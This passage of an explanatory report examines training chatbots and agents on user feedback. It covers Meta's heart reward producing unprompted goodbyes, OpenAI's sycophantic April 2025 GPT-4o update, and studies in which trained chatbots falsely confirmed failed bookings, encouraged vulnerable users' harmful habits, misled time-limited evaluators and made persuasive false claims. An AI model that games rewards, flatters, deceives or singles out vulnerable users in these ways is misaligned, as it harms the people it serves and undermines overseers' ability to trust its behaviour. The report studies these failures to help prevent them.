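| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. These were gains of 0.0097 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.0007 to 0.0187) and 0.028 percentage points (0.0187 to 0.0374). The heart model had predicted larger relative gains, about 18% and 33%, but both predictions fall within these intervals.

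The moderate result is less certain than the reported interval implies. Han and colleagues calculated the intervals as if every prompt were independent, but they assigned users, not prompts, and some users give hearts much more freely than others. If this clustering increased the variance by a fifth, the moderate gain would no longer be statistically significant, while the aggressive gain would remain significant after an eightfold increase.

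The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. Even if hearts cause users to return and the odds ratio of 1.08 applies at this scale, a rise of 0.028 percentage points would increase the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. The experiment shows convincingly that training can produce more hearts, but it gives little reason to expect more satisfied users.

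The mean helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. The differences in points are more informative than these percentages because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. The moderate version's drop of 0.07 points implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time, and the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 implies about 56%. The loss per reply is modest, but it could affect far more replies than the 280 that gained a heart.

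### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The aggressive version had started ending conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said bye, and it did the same when they typed more. In another example, a user sent a greeting, and a high-scoring reply was that it had been nice chatting.

A user gets what they came for, thanks the chatbot and puts a heart on its friendly farewell. The heart may be for the whole conversation, but the training data attaches it to the last message. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, so the reward model learned to score farewells highly, and the policy then learned to produce them even when nobody was leaving.

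The reward model's input included the conversation, so in principle it could have learned that a goodbye is only good when the user is ending the chat. But the older chatbot presumably said few unprompted goodbyes, so the data would have contained few examples of users ignoring them. Overrating such goodbyes is the kind of error on unfamiliar outputs that drives over-optimisation.

The training set-up made the problem worse. The heart model scored one reply at a time, so a reply lost no reward for cutting off a useful conversation. Each reward also had its own prompts, so the helpfulness model never scored the replies that the heart model scored. The helpfulness reward could curb the problem only indirectly, through what the policy learned on other prompts.

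Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A question such as "How can I help you further?" keeps the conversation going, and users tend to send hearts when it ends. Han and colleagues say they saw reward hacking only in the aggressive version, since the moderate one didn't repeat its goodbyes. But the moderate version's "bye" rate had nearly tripled, so it seems to have had the same habit in a less obvious form.

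The goodbyes probably explain little of the gain in hearts. "Bye" messages rose from 0.72% to 2.8% of all messages. Even if each extra one was twice as likely as average to receive a heart, that would raise the overall heart rate by only about 2%. Much of the remaining gain may come from tone. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

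Meta counted hearts per prompt, which may also have contributed to the increase. If a user gives one heart per conversation and the chatbot ends that conversation after eight prompts instead of ten, hearts per prompt rise by 25% with no extra hearts. Hearts per user would have been a safer measure.

### Setting a minimum for helpfulness

Meta's remedy was to try several weights for the heart reward and pick a moderate one. For future work, Han and colleagues propose counting the heart reward only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. A farewell would still earn the reward when the user is leaving, but not in answer to "hello", even if the model predicts many hearts for it.

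Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, tested a rule of this kind on mathematics problems. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. Brevity was easier, so the model learned it first and its accuracy suffered. Cutting the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. When they rewarded brevity only in correct answers, accuracy on a hard competition test rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with their own algorithm. The share of answers over 4,000 tokens also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with theirs.

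The rule should be harder to apply to a chatbot. A program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct, but the helpfulness score comes from another reward model, which a policy can also learn to exploit. A fixed minimum would also be strict for some requests and lax for others, because Bradley-Terry scores for different requests need not share a scale. Xu and colleagues' method can avoid this scale problem by converting each score into the estimated probability that the reply beats a reference reply to the same request. The minimum could then be, for example, a 50% chance of beating the old chatbot's reply.

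Another option is to reward a different user behaviour, such as continuing the conversation. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a reward model trained to predict whether the user would continue, and a 30-day A/B test that measured retention directly. Under that reward, an unprompted goodbye should score badly. But a chatbot that makes it hard for people to leave would score well, and that would be little better for a user who needs to sleep.

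Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) were warier of user reactions in a later Meta project. Their paper, *CharacterFlywheel*, describes 15 versions of a model behind the role-playing characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried predicting hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would reply within ten minutes. Thumbs-up had the same problem as hearts, because users often gave them at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. Users also tended to reward the final answer but not the clarifying questions, which trained the model towards long replies and away from asking what the user meant.

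Nie and colleagues concluded that these signals were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. They kept only the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation, which they used to help select replies for fine-tuning. The main reward came from trained annotators' comparisons, which Han and colleagues had hoped to move beyond.

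## ChatGPT in April 2025: thumbs-up data and a flattering model

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a direct reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it shouldn't have. When somebody mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes more worrying replies that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

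OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Complaints started right away, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week and the longer account on Friday 2 May.

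### How a new reward may have weakened an old one

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on thumbs data and, among other changes, altered how the model used memory and brought in more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

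As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose an honest answer earns 1 point more than a flattering one. The thumbs reward cuts that lead by 0.6 points, and so does another change. The honest answer still earns more under either change alone, but the two together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points, and training pushes the model towards it.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It published no weights and no ablation, an experiment that removes one change at a time to see which matters. Meta's heart experiment, which varied one weight and held the others fixed, is much better evidence about cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion by teams inside OpenAI, that they had put too much weight on exchanges users liked, but don't describe the tests behind it.

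OpenAI rolled back the April update, which employees called HH, to its late-March predecessor, GG. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and that included GG. OpenAI added the new thumbs reward only in HH, so something else must have contributed to GG's flattery, perhaps an earlier use of the same kind of data.

Research on other models gives further reason not to blame user feedback alone. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sycophancy tests after each stage of training. In all nine cases, the models had reached at least 92% of their later sycophancy score before any preference training. That training raised the score in only four cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models learned from fixed sets of comparisons,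 not from a reward based on live ratings, so OpenAI's explanation could still be right. But removing thumbs data from training may not eliminate the flattery.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people prefer agreeable answers, using three public datasets of human choices between answers. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, the more agreeable answer won 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8%, with ties in the rest. Much of this preference was harmless, because the user's claim was valid and deserved agreement. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap grew to 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, so the bias depends heavily on who gives the scores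 and what they are asked to judge. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is probably the most like ChatGPT's thumbs-up data.

Developers can also create this bias without any feedback from users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for 20 values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views. After 1,000 steps of GRPO, a small Llama model trained with this rubric agreed inappropriately 6 percentage points more often than one trained with a rubric for the opposite value. The average difference across all 20 values was about 3 points.

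### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and OpenAI was researching related problems. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

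Expert testers came closest to catching the problem, and their impressions were more accurate than the metrics. OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in what it calls "vibe checks". It says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these checks, but some testers said the model felt slightly off. The programmer Simon Willison took the vibe checks as more evidence that the AI industry relies on vibes. A clearer warning came from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, according to three employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

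OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. In the test of the HH model, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day, according to four employees. OpenAI launched the model because of these results and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test couldn't reveal the problem because it had the same bias as the training signal. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, so it gets more thumbs-up in the test. The good result showed that training had worked, but not that the model had become more useful. The flattering refund agent described earlier would also do well in such a test, despite serving customers worse.

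A second measurement adds evidence only if its errors are at least partly independent of the first one's. Suppose an update scores 2 points higher than the old model on the training reward. If real gains and bias are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and noise is negligible, the best estimate of the real gain is 1 point. If an A/B test with the same bias also shows a gain of 2 points, the estimate stays at 1, however many users take part. If the test's bias is independent but has the same variance, the estimate rises to 1.33 when the test shows a gain of 2 points and falls to 0.67 when it shows no gain.

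The A/B test may even have added to the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI built many candidate versions, kept a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tried those on users. Picking the users' favourite is a form of best-of-N selection. If the finalists were about equally capable but some flattered users more, the most flattering one would tend to win.

In its first account, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A compliment may please a user today and annoy them by the end of the week, and an A/B test that mostly counts immediate reactions will miss the annoyance. The test may also have correctly measured what most users liked, and the people who complained in public may have been unusual. Even then, the majority's approval wouldn't show that the advice was good for them.

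### What OpenAI promised and what it did

Across the two accounts, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good
- add sycophancy tests to its launch process and improve its other evaluations
- take expert testers more seriously, and let volunteers try some models before release
- give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback
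- announce small updates too, along with their known limitations
- give users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

OpenAI's clearest published follow-up came with GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that changing a system prompt is easy but has less effect than further training, so the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores being better. In early A/B tests of the standard model, a random sample of replies showed that sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. Sampling replies this way is a much better check than asking whether users liked them.

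However, OpenAI didn't report whether the same grader produced the training reward and the test scores. If it did, GPT-5 could have learned subtler flattery that the grader failed to detect in both training and testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite a somewhat reassuring comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, who found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though GPT-5 missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

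Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that competition had never been stronger. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had also been good at getting users to return daily, so OpenAI still had a commercial reason to favour a model that people found agreeable.

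OpenAI did broaden its tests that month, working with more than 170 mental health experts on an update and adding evaluation sets for emotional reliance and mental health. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test in which researchers took recent conversations with an older model, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and used automatic graders to check for disallowed content and deception. Replaying ordinary conversations can expose problems that a fixed set of difficult prompts misses, but only if a grader checks for them.

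Public reporting on sycophancy has decreased. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no section on it, and neither does OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models that ChatGPT adopted that August. Both include tests of emotional reliance, a related but separate issue. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, but outsiders can't compare these newer models with the GPT-5 figures.

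The August 2026 launch of GPT-5.6 Sol also involved conflicting evidence. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of its replies complied with OpenAI's policy, down from 96.7% for the previous model. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies during its online experiments, released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Unlike in April 2025, the online check looked at the replies themselves and not just at whether users liked them.

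### Does remembering the user make flattery worse?

In its longer account, OpenAI says that user memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a general increase. If memory does have this effect, a developer can make a model more flattering through its context, without changing its weights.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with two weeks of real conversations from 38 students. They gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which other users thought the poster had behaved badly. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. They compared replies without context to replies that drew on a memory profile, a summary of what the student's conversations revealed.

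With a profile, the rate of sycophantic replies rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. It didn't change significantly for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. The full conversations had much smaller effects on the first three models, between 2 and 12 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of the difference. Even unrelated synthetic conversations made some models more agreeable.

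Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller but more consistent effect in 14 models, using 3,298 prompts written for invented users. Placing a matching profile directly before the prompt raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Somebody else's profile made little difference, which suggests the models were responding to the match with the user and not just to the extra text. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the prompt, the increase over the baseline shrank to 2.4 points.

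Together, the two studies make a general effect more plausible than it looked in May 2025, at least for some models, though neither tested ChatGPT's own memory feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for correcting the user. For instance, a refund agent needs the customer's order history but probably not a note that she hates being contradicted.

### What a thumbs-down is still good for

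Users' ratings can still be useful to developers despite the incident. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a user may spot a failure that no test covers. But people can also press thumbs-down because an honest answer disappointed them. A developer who uses every thumbs-down as a penalty will discourage some honest answers along with the mistakes.

Treating negative feedback as a reason to investigate is safer. For the GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 cards, OpenAI collected conversations that users had flagged for factual errors and had newer models answer the same prompts. A grader with web access then checked the facts. On these prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol had a factual error rate roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. Users' complaints determined which conversations went into the test, but a model couldn't raise its score by pleasing users. The test leaves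 out errors that users never noticed or were happy to hear.

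## Experiments in which the people giving scores can be misled

The flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update was so obvious that users complained right away. A bad reward is harder to spot if the people giving the scores can't see the agent's mistakes, or if the mistakes harm only a few of them. Researchers have mostly studied these cases with language models playing the users, because deliberately training a chatbot to exploit real people would be hard to justify.

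### Simulated users with bad judgement

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots in four settings. In three, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful habit, asked a general chatbot whether to try something risky for the first time, or asked it about politics. In the fourth, the closest to agent work, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, hotel or restaurant with a tool that always returned an error the user couldn't see.

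A language model, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions described what the user wanted, such as support for a bad habit. In each round, the researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which raises the probability of replies labelled good and lowers that of replies labelled bad, without needing paired replies. They repeated the process with new conversations from the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising. GPT-4o-mini judged how harmful the replies had become.

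The chatbot started as a safety-trained model that behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful ways of winning approval in all four settings. It encouraged the therapy users' habits, agreed with extreme political views and left out the drawbacks of risky choices. When a booking failed, it often told the user that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of booking. Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

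The researchers designed these users to reward bad replies, so we can't use the results to estimate how often real feedback would have the same effect. Some details were also unrealistic, since few booking tools fail every time. But the booking setting doesn't depend on gullible users, because anyone who can't see the tool's output will be pleased to hear that their table is booked, just as a customer would be to hear that a refund is on its way.

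### Harm to one user in fifty

Because most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging their gambling, Williams and colleagues also trained therapy chatbots on mixed groups, in which only some users approved of harmful encouragement. These vulnerable users came with profiles suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' profiles described independent people. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else suitable advice.

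A chatbot earns more reward by treating the two groups differently than by treating them alike, provided it can tell them apart. Suppose a harmful reply raises a vulnerable user's rating by as much as it lowers anyone else's. The reply then increases the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. With 2% of users vulnerable, the chatbot needs a cue at least 49 times as common among them as among other users, and the profiles supplied a very strong cue.

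The training method may also have contributed. In a batch of 160 conversations, about three would involve vulnerable users. If those three got the highest ratings, they would be three of the ten positive examples, a much larger share than their roughly 2% of the batch.

Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, with half of the users vulnerable. The chatbot learned to use even an arbitrary cue, such as a favourite colour, when it matched the groups perfectly. When both groups opened with identical messages and the chatbot had to infer each user's group from the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. These tests show that the cue doesn't need to mention gullibility, but they don't show that a faint cue would be enough when only one user in fifty is vulnerable.

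This kind of harm is hard to see in averages. If an update improves replies by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale for 98% of users and makes them 4 points worse for the other 2%, average quality still rises by about 0.02 points. The average user rating rises by more, because the 2% like the worse replies they get.

Spot checks can also easily miss the behaviour. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests may be even less likely to catch it, because their prompts may not contain the cues that trigger it. On tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the therapy chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model.

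Reading the chatbot's reasoning wasn't a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues had a therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning and caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its reply.

### Safety data and judges

To prevent the harm, Williams and colleagues first mixed examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little, even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. But the chatbot's scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safety data had worked.

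Next, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, filtering removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

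In the booking setting, filtering could stop the false confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking. The judge missed much of this subtler behaviour, even though it had access to the tool's errors and its instructions explained that hiding them from the user was deceptive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that training models to be truthful can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect.

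For an agent, an ordinary program can do part of the judge's work. A program that compares each confirmation with the booking log would catch every false confirmation. It wouldn't catch an agent that responds to an error by asking whether the user really wants to travel in this weather, so the developer would also need to track how many users give up on their bookings after an error.

### Larger models aren't always safer

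In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of the therapy, risky-advice and political settings. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated them than the other users.

In the therapy setting, larger models showed a smaller gap, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm, but in the other two settings they showed a bigger one (+0.81 for risky advice and +0.72 for politics). The therapy and risky-advice settings involve similar conversations, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed the risky-advice setting step by step to find out why the results differed. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and greater harm. Larger models were safer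 than smaller ones, as in the therapy setting, only after the researchers also described users' vulnerability openly and removed the differences in writing style between the groups.

Their explanation is that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at detecting when someone is seeking approval. If so, a more capable refund agent might be safer with customers whose records include a note that they need extra care, and more likely to exploit customers who sound as if they need it but have no such note.

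Safety training provided some protection, since two 7-billion-parameter models without it developed gaps in the therapy setting as large as those of the smallest chat models. But good behaviour at the start did not guarantee good behaviour after training. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began that setting with no gap, yet the 4-billion-parameter model ended up worse than the two smaller Qwen models. Most of the seven safety tests examined predicted the effects of training poorly. The main exception was a sycophancy test, which gave a clear prediction only for risky advice.

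The choice of algorithm may also matter. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO with five replies to each message, so a harmful reply can outscore the others only if the model already produces it occasionally. The selection method in the 2024 study could pick one very unusual reply out of 160 conversations and make it a tenth of the positive examples. This difference might explain why some of the newer models stayed safe, though the two studies also used different models and mostly different simulated users.

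### Evaluators with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reports an experiment with real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training with a reward model described earlier. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote short programs. The researchers trained both with PPO and had people judge 250 answers from before training and 250 from after, without telling them which were which.

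For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. The average passage is about 5,000 tokens long, and most people would need roughly 15 minutes to read it. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

The question-answering model was trained twice, once with a reward model built from judgements on this task and once with a general one built from votes in Chatbot Arena. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

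| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models had barely improved. Wen and colleagues found that correct answers fell by 1.8 percentage points with the general reward model. The evaluators had kept up their effort, using the full three minutes for the passages both times and spending slightly longer on the later programs. The trained question-answering model argued more consistently and used invented evidence more convincingly, while the trained programming model's faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass simple tests.

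These judgements would have been of little use as rewards, as measured by Youden's index, J. About half of the question-answering model's answers were right, so J was roughly one minus twice the error rate. It fell from about 0.18 to 0.04 after training with the general reward model, and from 0.14 to −0.17 after training with the task reward model, where the evaluators did worse than a coin toss. The earlier calculations treated J as a fixed property of the judge, but here it fell as the model's answers changed. A developer who measures raters' accuracy before training therefore can't assume that it will stay the same.

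### Missing pages

It's less clear that ordinary training would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the experiment's code. Carroll had co-led the 2024 study of simulated users, so at least one of the critics took the danger seriously.

The code had cut the passages to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passages. Because the model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise one, training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

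Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only this setting and didn't repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had milder versions of the same problem, with roughly a third of the prompts cut short, but Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect there.

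A reply from Wen and colleagues appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argued that cutting off long texts is common in training, and that hiding the passage simulated the situation of people who have no time to check it. The second point is reasonable, but the original paper should have explained why it hid the passage, since it presented the set-up as standard practice.

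The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model's answers after training. The new run suggests that missing information was the cause, and that a model may learn to answer correctly when a correct answer is possible and the reward reflects correctness. Wen and colleagues' own control experiment supports this. When they rewarded true correctness, accuracy improved and the evaluators approved far fewer of the wrong answers than after the original training. Before training on customers' ratings, a developer of a refund agent should therefore ask whether customers can see what the agent actually did.

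### Training on an audience's choices

A seller may not care whether customers judge a product description accurately, as long as they buy. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who read two messages, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou fine-tuned each model on the messages the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments, which gave slightly larger gains on average.

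The table shows results for the second version. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50%, and the other columns give the share of messages with false or misleading claims.

| | Gain in win rate | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
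| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou also measured populist language in the election messages and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts, and both increased in both models. The most striking increase was in Qwen's posts, where false claims rose by 188.6%. That is about three more posts in every hundred, which is still a lot for a news account.

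The false claims probably explain only a small part of the gains. The share of Llama's sales pitches containing false claims rose by 0.32 percentage points. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would account for about 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. Llama's posts became more popular while their false claims decreased. The models seem to have learned a more persuasive style that often came with a few more made-up claims. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of this increase came from the audience's preferences and how much from fine-tuning on the model's own writing.

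El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time. This is good evidence that training with a simulated audience can make a model more persuasive to real people, at least in this task. It's weaker evidence about deception, because these pitches had one of the smallest increases in false claims.

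### Signs of the same problem in real conversations

Real users seem to approve of some replies that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed Claude moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

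In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems received thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies didn't reliably discourage these problems. The link with thumbs-up ratings is a correlation, and Sharma and colleagues point out that some people may want to defer to the chatbot. But some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, and a thumbs-up given before the regret would still have counted in the reply's favour.

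Paid annotators have weaknesses too, but Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will score it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about the person giving the score. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. These users were often in crisis or isolated, which doesn't necessarily make them easy to mislead, but a developer would want to check on them. A reviewer would have to read about 900 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such user, so it makes more sense to search for these conversations and judge the replies directly.

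## Cursor: retraining a coding agent every few hours on user behaviour

Programmers can check a coding agent's work more easily than most people can check a chatbot's advice, because they can read, run and delete the code. Cursor, which makes the AI code editor of the same name, turns what programmers do with the code into a reward. It did this first with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit, and then with Composer, an agent that reads and edits files and runs commands. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November, as Engadget reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

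### When a suggestion is worth showing

Cursor's Tab model tries to predict a programmer's next change whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The editor may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model, which was handling over 400 million requests a day at the time.

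Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes no model could know what the programmer will do next, so Tab also has to learn when to suggest nothing. In 2022 GitHub's Copilot used a separate small model that scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it trained the model with a policy gradient. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0.

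If the programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion therefore gives a positive reward on average when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance gets −0.15. Cursor could raise the threshold to 50% by using rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

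The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If that increase is relative and the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if the old accept rate was 30%, programmers would have accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions and rejected 700. In the same situations, the new model would make 790 suggestions, and programmers would accept 303 and reject 487. A filter that just hid some of the old suggestions could match this only if it hid almost none that programmers would have accepted, so Tab's suggestions probably also got better, or perhaps just shorter and easier to accept.

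To count rejections, developers have to decide how to interpret a user not pressing a key. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Tab's training, which records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This rule also penalises a suggestion when the programmer is interrupted, for example by a phone call. Even so, a missing key press is much stronger evidence of rejection than a missing heart on Meta AI, because a programmer who doesn't want the suggestion usually has to write something else.

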